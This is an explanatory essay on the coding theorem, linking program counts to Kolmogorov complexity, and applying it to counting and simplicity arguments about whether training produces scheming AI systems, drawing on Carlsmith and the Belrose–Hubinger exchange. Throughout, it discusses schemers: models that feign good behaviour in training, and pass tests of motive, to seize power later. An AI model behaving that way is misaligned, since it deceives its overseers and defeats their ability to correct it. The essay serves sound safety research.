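# Counting Programs: The Coding Theorem and Simplicity Arguments about Scheming

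## Programs, universal machines and the question about scheming

In the AI safety literature, scheming means behaving well during training in order to gain power afterwards. Researchers disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce an AI system that does this. The disagreement is partly about counting (how many of the models that would do well in training are schemers) and partly about simplicity (whether a schemer is simpler to arrive at than a model with the goal its trainers wanted). The coding theorem, a result from the 1970s in the mathematical study of computer programs, is relevant to both because, under one precise way of counting, any output that a large share of programs produce can also be produced by a short program.

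Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sorts deceptive AI systems by how specific their deception is. The broadest group includes any system that pretends to be more aligned than it is. A narrower group understands the training process and aims at whatever scores well in it. Schemers are the members of that narrower group that behave well in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs, in pursuit of a goal of their own. An aligned model behaves well in training because it has the goal its trainers intended. Carlsmith's nearest term for such a model is "training saint".

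Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a model that trainers reward for collecting gold coins within an episode, roughly the period of activity over which training scores it. An aligned model collects coins because it values getting coins in the episode. A schemer might value only paperclips, over all future time, and collect the same coins because a high score keeps training from changing that goal. The two can behave identically in training, in which case the training data give no reason to prefer one hypothesis to the other. Tests of motive may not help either, since a schemer has an incentive to pass them. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model produced by baseline training methods will be a schemer, if it is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat above human level. Unless researchers can read motives from a network's internals, such an estimate has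 to rely on something besides the model's behaviour.

### The counting argument

In the gold-coin case, an aligned model has to value gold coins in the episode. A model that values reward itself can also score well without being aligned or a schemer, and so can a model with a slightly wrong goal that happens to track gold coins closely. These goals are all specific, whereas a schemer's goal can be nearly anything long-term. A model that valued paperclips, staples or happiness over all time would have a reason to score well now, provided that scoring well is a good route to power. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training.

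On what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, training probably selects a schemer, absent some further argument, because schemer-like goals outnumber other goals. This inference is contentious, and Carlsmith does not rely on it. The natural way to justify it is to assume that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its score, is equally likely to pick any individual high-scoring model. It may not be. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he didn't necessarily eat Chinese, or even probably, just because his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Huge ratios can also matter less than they seem to. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and a training process that halves the number of remaining candidates with each step. A hundred steps would cancel the ratio, and a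 large training run may contain a million.

The hazy counting argument is weaker, but it is the one that actually influences Carlsmith's view. On this argument, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong story about why training would avoid it. The argument doesn't assume a uniform distribution over models. It still depends partly on the variety of goals that could lead to scheming, since Carlsmith would not give similar weight to the idea that a model plays along because it wants its developers to get raises. Carlsmith calls the argument "unprincipled and informal".

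The simplicity argument starts from the same variety of goals. If SGD favours simple models, and almost any long-term goal can lead a model to scheme, then training can select the simplest of many possible goals. An aligned model, however, must have the goal its trainers intended, even if that goal is complicated. Carlsmith distinguishes this argument from the counting argument. Schemers could be the most probable class of models, under some way of assigning probabilities, even if no individual schemer's algorithm is simple.

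Whether the two arguments really differ depends on what one counts. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that inferring probabilities from numbers of outcomes gives contradictory answers when the outcomes are divided up differently. In the extreme case, if every question is divided into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a probability of one half. They conclude that the counts are worthless as evidence. Even without going that far, one can accept that a count needs a unit. A desire for paperclips could be counted as one goal, or as a separate goal for every size and colour of paperclip. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that the space of possible goals is ill-defined and apparently infinite, so it calls for a measure (a rule that gives each region of the space its share) rather than a literal tally. A network on a real computer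 does have a finite number of parameter settings, but many settings can produce the same behaviour.

The unit counted here is the program. Every program has a definite length, only finitely many have any given length, and the coding theorem relates the count of programs to simplicity.

### Universal machines and self-delimiting programs

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal machine can do the job of any of them. It reads a prefix that identifies the other machine, then that machine's program, and produces whatever the other machine would have produced. An interpreter for a programming language works in much the same way.

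Chaitin gives a simple construction of a universal machine in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975). He numbers all the machines. The universal machine reads its input until it reaches the first 1. If that 1 comes after i zeros, it runs the rest of the input as a program for machine number i. To run a program for machine 5, one puts 000001 in front of it, which adds six bits however long the program is.

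The definition of a universal machine used here requires the fixed prefix, which some machines that can simulate all others lack. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes one that accepts only unbroken runs of ones and identifies each program by the length of its run. A 20-bit program then becomes more than a million ones. There is no limit to how many bits translation can add, so program length on such a machine would be useless as a measure of simplicity.

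The programs must be self-delimiting, which means the machine can tell from the bits it has already read that a program is over, without a blank or full stop after it. No valid program can therefore be the beginning of another. Bédard illustrates the idea with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. A reader can divide the stream 0111010110 in only one way, into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110, and recognises the end of each codeword as soon as its last bit arrives. Ordinary decimal numerals are not self-delimiting, because a reader who sees a 1 cannot know whether it is the whole number or the start of 10.

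### Program complexity and algorithmic probability

The program complexity K(x) of an output x is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine. Its standard name is prefix Kolmogorov complexity. The output can be any finite string of bits, such as a text, a picture or the file that holds a trained model.

A program that outputs a million zeros needs an instruction to repeat a digit and the number one million. The instruction has the same length however many repetitions there are, and the number takes 39 bits in a simple self-delimiting code from Bédard's notes. For a record of a million fair coin flips, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole record. That program is slightly longer than a million bits, because it must also include the record's length to mark its own end.

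"Almost certainly" is justified because there are too few short programs. There are 2^n possible records of n flips but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, and each program has at most one output. So fewer than one record in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record.

Algorithmic probability, or m(x), takes in all the programs for x and not only the shortest. Chaitin's picture of it is a machine whose program tape holds the results of separate tosses of a fair coin. The value of m(x) is the chance that this machine halts with output x. A particular program of three bits comes up one time in eight, and a particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2^(−k), which gives

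m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over every program p that outputs x, and |p| is the length of p in bits.

When coin flips spell out the output directly, a million flips come up all zeros with probability 2^(−1,000,000), the same as any other record of that length. If the flips spell out a program instead, and a 200-bit program outputs the million zeros, the zeros appear with probability at least 2^(−200). A typical patternless record still has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) or less. Bédard compares the change to moving a monkey from a typewriter to a computer.

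The sum is finite because programs are self-delimiting. If programs did not have to mark their own end, the prefix for a machine that ignores its input and always prints x could be followed by any string, and each result would be a new program for x. There are 2^n strings of length n, each with weight 2^(−n), so every length would add the same amount to the sum and the total would be infinite. With self-delimiting programs, a sequence of coin flips can begin with at most one valid program, so the chances of different programs cannot add up to more than 1. Summed over all outputs, they come to less than 1 because the machine runs forever on some sequences of flips. How much less depends on the choice of universal machine.

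### The coding theorem

The shortest program for x is one term in the sum, so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). Other programs for x add to this. Bédard considers an output with three programs of the minimum length and four that are one bit longer, which together contribute 5 × 2^(−K(x)) to m(x). The coding theorem limits how large this factor can get, however long the output is. It states that K(x) equals −log2 m(x) up to a constant that depends on the machine and not on x.

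An output that random programs produce with probability 2^(−200) must therefore have a program of about 200 bits, plus at most the constant. Rankings of outputs by m(x) and by K(x) can disagree only about outputs whose scores lie within that constant of each other. If training resembled drawing programs at random, saying that many programs produce a particular model and saying that the model is simple would be giving the same reason twice. That is a big assumption, and the theorem applies to individual outputs, whereas schemers are a class of models.

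The two quantities came from people with different aims. Ray Solomonoff wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning, which required starting probabilities for Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. He obtained them by weighting all the programs that could have produced the data, and used the shortest program only as an auxiliary idea. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he set out the basic ideas in a report of November 1960; his long journal paper appeared in 1964. Andrei Kolmogorov, who wanted to measure the information in a single object, published the shortest-program definition in 1965. Gregory Chaitin, who was interested in randomness, arrived at it independently and published in 1966. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) reports that all three found that changing the universal machine shifts the length of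 the shortest program by at most a constant, and that many regard this finding as the birth of the field.

Solomonoff's sum diverged because, as described above, its programs were not self-delimiting. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, and Chaitin fixed this in the 1970s. Levin (1974), in *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth) and Aspects of the Foundation of Probability*, proposed a new definition of Kolmogorov's quantity of information. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* credits Levin with the coding theorem and dates it to the same year. Chaitin presented his own version at a symposium in October 1974 and published it the following July, with the equation between program size and probability in the abstract. He pointed out that the equation turns any result about one quantity into a result about the other. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal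 Probability*, found that nobody had yet written out a proof in English for the case where the program receives side information, and supplied one.

### The uncomputability of K

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Bédard's proof supposes that such a program exists and uses it as a routine inside another program, which goes through all strings in order until it finds one with complexity above 2,000 bits, and prints that string. Suppose the routine and the surrounding instructions take 1,000 bits, and the number 2,000 takes another 21. Then a 1,021-bit program prints a string that, according to the routine, has no program of 2,000 bits or fewer, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for a longer routine with a higher threshold, because the number of bits needed to write down the threshold grows only with its logarithm. The proof is formally similar to Berry's paradox about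 "the smallest number with no description of twenty syllables or fewer", a phrase that describes the number in nineteen.

One can still approximate K(x) from above, as Hutter notes. One way is to run all programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length eventually falls to K(x), but in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and there is no general method for deciding whether it will ever halt. The same procedure approximates m(x) from below, since each program that prints x adds its weight to the total when it halts.

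This makes high complexity much harder to establish than low complexity. A short program for a model is enough to show that its complexity is low. But Chaitin proved, as Bédard also does, that every consistent system of axioms has a limit above which no particular string can be proved complex. If the limit for the standard axioms of set theory were 5,000 bits, nearly all strings of 6,000 bits would have complexity above it, but this could not be proved from those axioms for any one of them. A trained model is far larger than that. Someone who holds that aligned models are more complex than schemers, and wants to quantify the difference, will probably have to rely on a judgement about how briefly the intended goal could be described, because no calculation of K is available.

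## Why a simple output has many programs

The easy half of the coding theorem relies only on the fact that some program of K(x) bits outputs x, so it holds even though nobody can calculate K(x) in general. When x is simple, this program is short. The machine leaves any input after the program unread, so those bits can take any values without changing the output. Each choice of bits counts as a separate program, so a simple output has many of them.

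### Unread bits

Suppose a 200-bit program outputs x, and consider all 1,000-bit strings. If a string begins with that program, the machine reads those 200 bits, outputs x and never reads the other 800. Those 800 bits can be anything, so 2^800 of the strings begin with this program and produce x. A 201-bit program would leave 799 bits unread, so half as many strings would begin with it.

In general, a program of k bits accounts for 2^(n−k) of the strings of n bits, as long as n is at least k. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, so

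program count of x ≥ 2^(n−K(x)).

Any other programs for x add their own strings. Because programs are self-delimiting, no string can begin with two of them, so the contributions simply add up:

program count of x = Σ 2^(n−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs for x that have at most n bits. Dividing by 2^n, the number of n-bit strings, gives the share of strings that lead to x:

(program count of x) / 2^n = Σ 2^(−|p|).

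The share of n-bit strings that begin with a program for x is the sum that defines m(x), without the programs longer than n bits. Adding one bit to n doubles both the total number of strings and the number that begin with each program already in the sum, so the share never falls. It rises whenever x has a program of exactly the new length. Every program for x has a finite length and eventually enters the sum, so the share approaches m(x) as n grows. The hard half of the coding theorem is that m(x) cannot be more than a constant factor above 2^(−K(x)), the share from the shortest program alone.

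The lower bound holds for every output, but it is tiny for most of them. Gács (2021) points out in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that a string of n bits always has a program of about n + 2 log2 n bits plus a constant. A patternless record of a million coin flips is therefore guaranteed a share of about 2^(−1,000,040), reduced by a constant factor.

### A toy machine

Suppose a machine has only four programs, none of which is the beginning of another. Programs 0 and 110 both output A, 10 outputs B, and 111 outputs C.

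Of the eight three-bit strings, four (000, 001, 010 and 011) begin with 0 and lead to A. Two (100 and 101) begin with 10 and lead to B. The string 110 leads to A and 111 leads to C. So A gets five strings, B two and C one. Counting only the shortest program for each output would give A four, B two and C one, since each extra bit in a program halves the number of strings that begin with it. A's fifth string comes from its second program, 110.

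For strings of one or two bits, A's share is a half. At three bits it rises to 5/8, and it stays there because A has no programs longer than three bits. For example, 640 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings lead to A. So m(A) is 5/8, and −log2 m(A) is about 0.68, compared with a program complexity of 1.

This machine can only output three letters, so it is not universal. On a universal machine, every output has infinitely many programs, so its share keeps rising toward m(x) without reaching it. The toy machine also finishes a program on every string of three bits or more. A universal machine runs forever on some strings, and no general method can identify them all, so nobody could fill in the same table for it at large n.

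### What to count

The program count includes programs with bits that the machine never reads. One could reasonably exclude these programs, and on the toy machine the choice matters.

| What one counts on the toy machine | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of three bits, unread bits allowed | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Programs of exactly three bits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every program once | 2 | 1 | 1 |

B has a shorter program than C, but only the top row ranks it higher. Counting only three-bit programs puts C above B, and counting only two-bit programs would leave just B.

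A universal machine behaves better, because its programs can contain padding of their own. It can imitate a machine that reads a program for x, then reads a stretch of junk, and only then outputs x. The junk is part of the program, so no bits go unread. To make the whole thing exactly n bits long, the program has to specify where the junk stops, which takes about K(n) bits. That leaves roughly n − K(n) − K(x) bits free to vary. The K(n) bits are the same expense for every output, so an output whose shortest program is ten bits shorter is still guaranteed about a thousand times as many programs of length n. (The exceptions are outputs that n itself helps to describe, such as a string of n zeros.)

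When counting programs of an exact length, one should compare the counts for different outputs with each other, not with the total number of strings of that length. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* shows that, on a self-delimiting universal machine, the chance that a random n-bit string is a complete halting program tends to zero as n grows, because the chances for all lengths add up to at most 1. On a universal machine that can see where its input ends, the chance stays above zero.

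Giving every program equal weight, up to some maximum length, also favors simple predictions, because short programs can be padded with junk code. The opening post of the online discussion *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* compares a program of 1,000 bits with one of 2,000 bits that makes a different prediction. Inserting 1,000 bits of code that never runs into the short program produces nearly 2^1000 variants, each about as long as the other program. If every program below some enormous limit had the same weight, the simpler prediction would still be about 2^1000 times as probable. The post suggests a limit of 10^90 bytes and concludes that equal weighting would barely differ in practice from the usual weighting by 2^(−length).

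The usual weighting doesn't favour simplicity twice, once through the weights and once through the number of padded copies, as the post worried, because the weights already discount the copies. Suppose that marking off the dead code takes 20 bits. Each padded copy then has 2,020 bits and a weight of 2^(−2020), so 2^1000 copies together weigh 2^(−1020), about a millionth of the original program's weight. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) uses a similar flat count to argue for Ockham's razor. It samples uniformly from all programs up to a length L, lets L grow without limit, and finds that the shortest program consistent with the observations dominates the count. The argument also works if one first draws a length from a distribution that falls more slowly than exponentially, and then draws a program of that length.

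Removing the padding altogether destroys the simplicity prior, because neither unread bits nor dead code can then turn one short program into many. In the bottom row of the toy table, for example, B and C tie because each has one program, even though the programs differ in length. In the extreme case, a numbering with exactly one program per function would give every function the same count.

This matters to the argument about scheming. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope parody the counting argument. In their parody, a network that memorises its training data can do almost anything on other inputs, whereas a network that generalises has to do something specific. There are therefore far more ways to memorise, so training should almost always produce a network that memorises. It doesn't, and they take this as evidence against counting arguments in general.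 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, replied in the comments that they had counted the wrong things.

Hubinger's example compares a program that needs n bits with one that needs 2n bits of basic logic and then uses m more bits to fill in its behaviour on unseen inputs. If n is 100 and m is 1,000, the longer design uses 1,200 bits. Among all strings of that length, 2^1100 encode the short program, because it reads only the first 100 bits and the other 1,100 are padding. Each of the longer design's 2^1000 variants has only one string. Counting behaviours therefore favours the longer design by 2^1000 to 1, while counting strings favours the short program by a factor of 2^100. So the parody refutes counting behaviours, but counting programs with padding predicts generalisation, as Hubinger says. The example doesn't settle whether the second count describes real training.

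### Are fair coin flips a form of indifference?

Hubinger described the count as indifferent across all infinite strings of bits. Belrose called this a misnomer because no normalised probability measure (one whose total is 1) can give every infinite string equal probability. Belrose also wrote that the measure in question gives exponentially more weight to short programs, which amounts to "baking in substantive assumptions about what's more likely". Hubinger answered that the exponential weighting follows from assuming that each new bit the machine reads is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and is not a separate assumption.

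Hubinger is right about the derivation, because the weights are the chances of flipping each program, and no further preference for short programs is needed. Belrose's claim about infinite strings is also mistaken as it stands. Bédard treats each infinite string as the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1, so that a program of k bits covers an interval of length 2^(−k). On the toy machine, A covers the interval from 0 to 1/2 and the one from 3/4 to 7/8. Choosing a point uniformly gives every point probability zero and every interval a probability equal to its length. This is a valid measure with a total of 1. *Why Occam's Razor* starts from this same uniform measure on infinite strings and obtains the simplicity prior by grouping the strings that a machine treats alike because it stops reading before they differ.

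Finite programs cannot all be equally likely, however, because there are infinitely many of them and any equal positive probability would add up to more than 1. The coin flips are uniform over the possible contents of the tape, not over programs. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) makes a related distinction. If someone first picks a finite number of tosses at random and then tosses the coin that many times, the chance that the result is a halting program is always less than the sum of 2^(−length) over all halting programs. On the toy machine that sum is 1, but someone who picked one, two or three tosses with equal probability would get a complete program only a third of the time.

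The strong bias towards short programs comes from the flips and the unread bits. Belrose, who knew the derivation, maintained the objection for a different reason, attributing the bias to the requirement that programs halt, which no algorithm can check. But the toy machine halts on every sequence of flips, so the requirement excludes nothing there, and its 1-bit program still has four times the weight of each 3-bit program. On a universal machine, the halting requirement discards some sequences but doesn't change the relative weights of the remaining programs.

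Belrose has a better case on whether the assumption is substantive. The indifference here is over the bits of a particular code. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give the example of a closed box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. If the code uses 0 for a vegetable and 1 for a fruit, with a second bit to separate apples from oranges, indifference about each bit gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code instead has one symbol for each object, indifference over the three symbols gives each object a probability of 1/3. Sunehag and Hutter accept this dependence on the code and treat indifference as a symmetry relative to a chosen representation.

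The fairness of the coin is an assumption too. If the toy machine's flips come up 1 nine times in ten, the most probable output is C, at 73%, even though its shortest program is longer than A's or B's. A gets 18% and B gets 9%. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, proved that a change of machine can compensate for a change of coin. His proof covers machines that may write output forever, and any computable source of bits that gives every individual infinite sequence probability zero, such as the nine-in-ten coin. Across all universal machines, such a source yields exactly the same set of priors as a fair coin. So fairness matters a great deal once the machine is fixed, but it does not pick out a special class of priors. Indifference about coin flips therefore can't justify a particular prior without an independent reason to use a particular machine.

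Hubinger grants much of this. He acknowledges the question of which universal machine to use, and says one should look for a prior that would generalise about as well as machine learning does. He also denies that the biases of real training are only about simplicity. But choosing a machine to fit what is known about machine learning is an empirical judgement, so any support it gives to a conclusion about schemers comes from that evidence, not from indifference. Belrose conceded that the dispute over that word might be terminological. The substantive question is whether training resembles coin flips on some suitable machine, and how the weights are derived doesn't help answer it.

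### Why the factor is two

There may seem to be no need to choose a coin. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, suspects that the preference for simplicity is more vacuous than it looks, and points out that any probability distribution over an infinite list of programs has to favour short programs in some sense. At most a thousand programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every program longer than the longest of these must therefore have a probability below 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for any other threshold.

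This guarantees very little about any two programs we might compare. A distribution can put 99% of its weight on a single program a million bits long and spread the rest over all the others. It satisfies Carlsmith's condition because the probabilities eventually become small, but that may happen only at lengths far beyond those that matter.

The condition also doesn't set the rate of decline. One commenter in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* argues that the number of programs grows exponentially with length, so their probabilities must fall at least exponentially. This is correct for averages: if all 2^n strings of n bits were programs, their average probability could be no higher than 2^(−n). But individual programs can be much more probable than the average. For example, we could pick one program of each available length n, give it a probability of 1/(n(n+1)), and divide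 any remaining probability among the other programs. The chosen program of 1,000 bits would then have a probability of about one in a million, whereas coin flips would give it 2^(−1000).

Requiring programs of equal length to have equal weight rules out that construction, but it doesn't force the weight to halve with each added bit. Giving every k-bit program a weight of 4^(−k) also meets the requirement, and that weight falls by a factor of four with each bit. To get a factor of exactly two, one has to assume that each bit is an independent fair coin flip. Suppose a schemer's program had 1,000 bits and an aligned model's had 1,020. Fair flips would favour the schemer's program by about a million to one, and weights of 4^(−k) would favour it by about a trillion to one. Under the slowly declining distribution, it would be only 4% more probable if both programs were among the chosen ones.

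## Why many programs imply a short program

Padding turns one short program into many long ones. The hard half of the coding theorem is the converse, that an output with enough programs must have a short one. Nothing so far guarantees this. Suppose an output x has 2^20 programs of 100 bits each and none shorter. Each comes up in the coin flips with probability 2^(−100), so together they give x a probability of 2^(−80). A single 80-bit program would give x the same probability, but K(x) is 100.

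A gap of 20 bits for one output would be consistent with the theorem, which allows for a constant. The theorem would fail if the gap kept growing without limit. Bédard points out that this would happen if longer and longer outputs had more and more programs of minimum length. A complicated output could then be as probable as a simple one, because so many complicated programs produce it. Gács remarks that it was not obvious in advance that this couldn't happen. If it could, a particular schemer in the dispute about scheming might have a high program count but no short program.

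### Naming an output by its place in a list

An output with many programs must also have a short one, because few outputs can have that many. Suppose an output x has 2^20 self-delimiting programs of up to 100 bits. There are at most 2^100 such programs in total, since each has a weight of at least 2^(−100) and the weights add up to at most 1. So at most 2^80 outputs can have 2^20 of these programs each. Given a list of those outputs, 80 bits are enough to specify x by its position.

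*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses this idea to show that an output with at least 2^r programs of up to L bits has a complexity of at most L − r plus a term that grows with the logarithm of L. Given L and r, a program can list all such outputs by running every program of up to L bits in parallel and adding an output to the list as soon as 2^r programs for it have halted. It doesn't have to determine whether the programs still running will halt.

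The weakness of this method is that the program must also include L and r. In the simple self-delimiting code from Bédard's notes, the number 100 takes 13 bits and the number 20 takes 9. Adding these to the 80-bit position gives 102 bits, which is longer than the 100-bit programs we started with, even before we add any instructions. The method does save bits when the numbers are bigger, but the overhead still grows with L, so no constant bounds it. The full proof avoids this overhead by giving probable and improbable outputs codewords from a single self-delimiting code, so the decoder can find the end of a codeword without L or r.

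### Reserving codewords

A program can only approach m(x) from below, which makes the coding theorem harder to prove. If a program could compute m(x), the proof would be short, because classical information theory has a standard way to give each outcome a codeword about as long as −log2 of its probability. Ruffini's sketch of the theorem applies this method directly to m(x) and assumes that a fixed decoder exists. But when a program has only an estimate of m(x), the codeword length it calculates can keep shrinking as the estimate rises.

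The solution is to give x a new, shorter codeword whenever the estimate has risen enough. The procedure runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total for each output, adding 2^(−length) whenever a program for that output halts. When the total for x first reaches 2^(−k), the procedure reserves a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. If one program raises the total past several powers of two at once, the procedure reserves a codeword only for the largest of them. No codeword may be the beginning of another, even if the two belong to different outputs.

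Bédard works through an example in which five programs halt one after another:

| Program that halts | Its output | Running total for that output | Codeword reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 01 | 1/16 | 00000 |
| 00110 | 11011 | 1/32 | 000010 |
| 000 | 1 | 1/8 | 0001 |
| 011101 | 11011 | 3/64 | none |
| 111 | 11011 | 11/64 | 0010 |

The output 11011 gets a six-bit codeword when its total reaches 1/32. Its next program raises the total to 3/64, which is below the 1/16 needed for a shorter codeword. The program 111 then raises the total above 1/8, so 11011 gets a four-bit codeword. The six-bit codeword is no longer needed but stays reserved.

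These leftovers cost little. Suppose the shortest codeword that x ever receives has k + 1 bits. All its other codewords are longer, and no two have the same length, so their combined weight is at most

2^(−(k+1)) + 2^(−(k+2)) + 2^(−(k+3)) + … = 2^(−k).

The running total for x reached 2^(−k), so this is no more than m(x). The reservations for all outputs together therefore weigh no more than the sum of all the m(x), which is less than 1. The codewords have k + 1 bits instead of k because, without the extra bit, the reservations could weigh twice as much and might not fit.

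### The Kraft–Chaitin construction

The codewords can exist only if their total weight is at most 1. Kraft's inequality, a classical result about codes, shows that this condition is also sufficient if all the lengths are known beforehand. The usual proof sorts the lengths and assigns the shortest codewords first. Here the order of the requests depends on which programs halt first, and the procedure can't take back a codeword after reserving it.

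A careless assignment of codewords can leave a later request unfilled. Suppose the requests are for codewords of two bits, two bits and one bit, in that order, with a total weight of 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1. If the two-bit requests receive 00 and 10, no one-bit codeword is left, because 0 is the beginning of 00 and 1 is the beginning of 10. If they receive 00 and 01 instead, the codeword 1 is still free.

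Chaitin's rule always assigns the first available codeword of the requested length, in numerical order. He credits N. J. Pippenger with the argument that this never fails. The argument treats a codeword of n bits as an interval of length 2^(−n) on the line from 0 to 1. Under the rule, the free part of the line always consists of intervals whose lengths are different powers of 1/2, with the shortest on the left. For example, assigning 00 leaves free intervals of lengths 1/4 and 1/2.

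Each new request preserves this pattern. We fill it from the left end of the shortest free interval that is long enough. If a request for 1/16 has to use an interval of length 1/2, the remainder splits into pieces of length 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4. No free interval had any of these lengths before, since otherwise we would have used it for the request.

So a request for n bits can fail only if every free interval is shorter than 2^(−n). These intervals all have different lengths, so their total length is also less than 2^(−n). Granting the request would then push the total weight of all requests above 1, which the calculation for the reservations has already ruled out.

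Gács uses a simpler packing. He cuts consecutive stretches off the line, one for each request, and uses only the largest codeword interval that fits inside each stretch. This wastes some space, and his codewords can be up to four bits longer than −log2 m(x), compared with two for Chaitin's. The origin of the construction is disputed. According to *The Coding Theorem*, an online exposition for a project on the simplicity bias of learning machines, a textbook by Downey and Hirschfeldt attributes it to Levin.

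### The decoder

A codeword for x is only useful if some program can turn it back into x. The decoder reruns the procedure from the beginning, making the same reservations in the same order. When it reserves the codeword on its tape, it prints the corresponding output and halts.

The decoder must also find the end of the codeword by itself. Chaitin and Bédard have it read another bit only after it has found a longer reserved codeword that starts with the bits already read. Those bits can't be a complete codeword, because no codeword is the beginning of another. The decoder is therefore an ordinary self-delimiting machine, and the universal machine can run it after reading a fixed prefix of length b.

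It remains to compare the length of the codeword with m(x). Let 2^(−k) be the largest power of two that the running total for x ever reaches. The total never reaches 2^(−(k−1)), so m(x), which is its limit, can't exceed 2^(−(k−1)). Hence −log2 m(x) is at least k − 1, and the codeword of k + 1 bits is at most two bits longer than −log2 m(x). Adding the prefix gives

K(x) ≤ −log2 m(x) + b + 2.

Setting c = b + 2 gives the hard half of the theorem. The easy half is that K(x) is at least −log2 m(x). Together, they show that the two quantities differ by at most c bits.

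### The example with 2^20 programs

In the example at the start, when the first program for x halts, the total for x becomes 2^(−100) and x gets a codeword of 101 bits. When two have halted, x gets a codeword of 100 bits, and when four have halted, one of 99 bits. Each further bit saved requires twice as many programs. After all 2^20 have halted, the total is 2^(−80) and the codeword has 81 bits, so x has a program of 81 + b bits. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) gives the general rule that if an output has k programs of n bits, it also has one of about n − log2 k bits, plus a constant.

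This contradicts the original supposition only if b is small. If the decoder's prefix takes 10 bits, x has a program of 91 bits, which contradicts the supposition that it has none shorter than 100. If the prefix takes 500 bits, the proof only provides a program of 581 bits, much longer than those x already has, and an output with exactly 2^20 shortest programs would then be possible.

The theorem is useful when the number of programs is large compared with 2^c. With the same 500-bit prefix, an output with 2^2,000 programs of 10,000 bits must also have a program of 8,501 bits or fewer. More 10,000-bit programs would lower this bound further, while the prefix would stay at 500 bits.

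### How many programs an output can have

The theorem also limits the number of programs that are nearly as short as the shortest. A program for x within d bits of the shortest weighs at least 2^(−K(x)−d), and all the programs for x together weigh at most 2^(c−K(x)), so there are at most 2^(d+c) such programs. Chaitin derives this bound from the theorem. When d = 0, no output, however long or complicated, has more than 2^c shortest programs.

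This bound is close to the truth for large d. Gács proves that the number of programs for x with exactly n bits is 2^(n−K(x,n)), up to a constant factor, where K(x,n) is the complexity of x and n together. A shortest program for x and a program for d are enough to describe both x and the length K(x) + d, because the length of the first program is K(x). The number of programs exactly d bits longer than the shortest is therefore at least about 2^(d−K(d)). For d = 1,000, writing down d takes 19 bits in the code used above, so there are at least about 2^981 and at most about 2^1,000 programs exactly 1,000 bits longer than the shortest, again up to constant factors.

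Suppose the coin flips have produced a program that outputs x, and we want to know which program it was. The chance that it was a particular program d bits longer than the shortest one that outputs x is at most 2^(−d), so each extra bit halves this upper limit.

The combined share of all the longer programs falls much more slowly. Ruffini mistakenly states as a theorem that the combined share of the programs of a given length also halves, up to a constant factor, with each bit beyond K(x). In his proof, the bound on the number of programs doubles with each bit while the weight of each program halves, so the bound on their combined weight stays constant. Gács's estimate also contradicts the claim. At 1,000 extra bits, about 2^981 programs with a weight of 2^(−K(x)−1,000) each add up to 2^(−K(x)−19), or roughly one part in 500,000 of the shortest program's weight. Halving with each bit would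 leave one part in 2^1,000.

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes the shortest programs as dominating an output's probability. This is correct up to a constant factor, since a single shortest program always contributes at least 2^(−c) of the total. But if c is 20, that minimum is only about a millionth, and longer programs could contribute nearly all the rest.

### The program count from both sides

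The unread bits after the shortest program already guarantee x a program count of at least 2^(n−K(x)). The upper limit now follows as well. The share of n-bit strings that lead to x never exceeds m(x), and m(x) is at most 2^(c−K(x)). So for every n from K(x) upwards,

2^(n−K(x)) ≤ program count of x ≤ 2^(n−K(x)+c).

Suppose one output has a complexity of 1,000 bits and another has 1,020. If c were 5, the simpler output would have between 2^15 and 2^25 times as many strings, or about 33,000 to 34 million times as many. If c were 30, the ratio would be between 2^(−10) and 2^50, so the more complicated output could have more strings.

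If a particular schemer's file is much more probable than a particular aligned model's because far more programs produce it, then the schemer's file also has a shorter program.

### What the constant contains

The constant c is the length of the decoder's prefix plus two bits for rounding. On a machine like Chaitin's, this prefix identifies a machine that runs all programs in parallel, keeps the totals, assigns the intervals and reads a codeword. The prefix's length is the same for every x, but it depends on how briefly the chosen universal machine can express these operations.

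The difference between K(x) and −log2 m(x) can be anything from 0 to c, and it can vary from one output to another, so subtracting c from every complexity doesn't remove the uncertainty. The shortest programs for two outputs with the same probability may differ in length by up to c bits.

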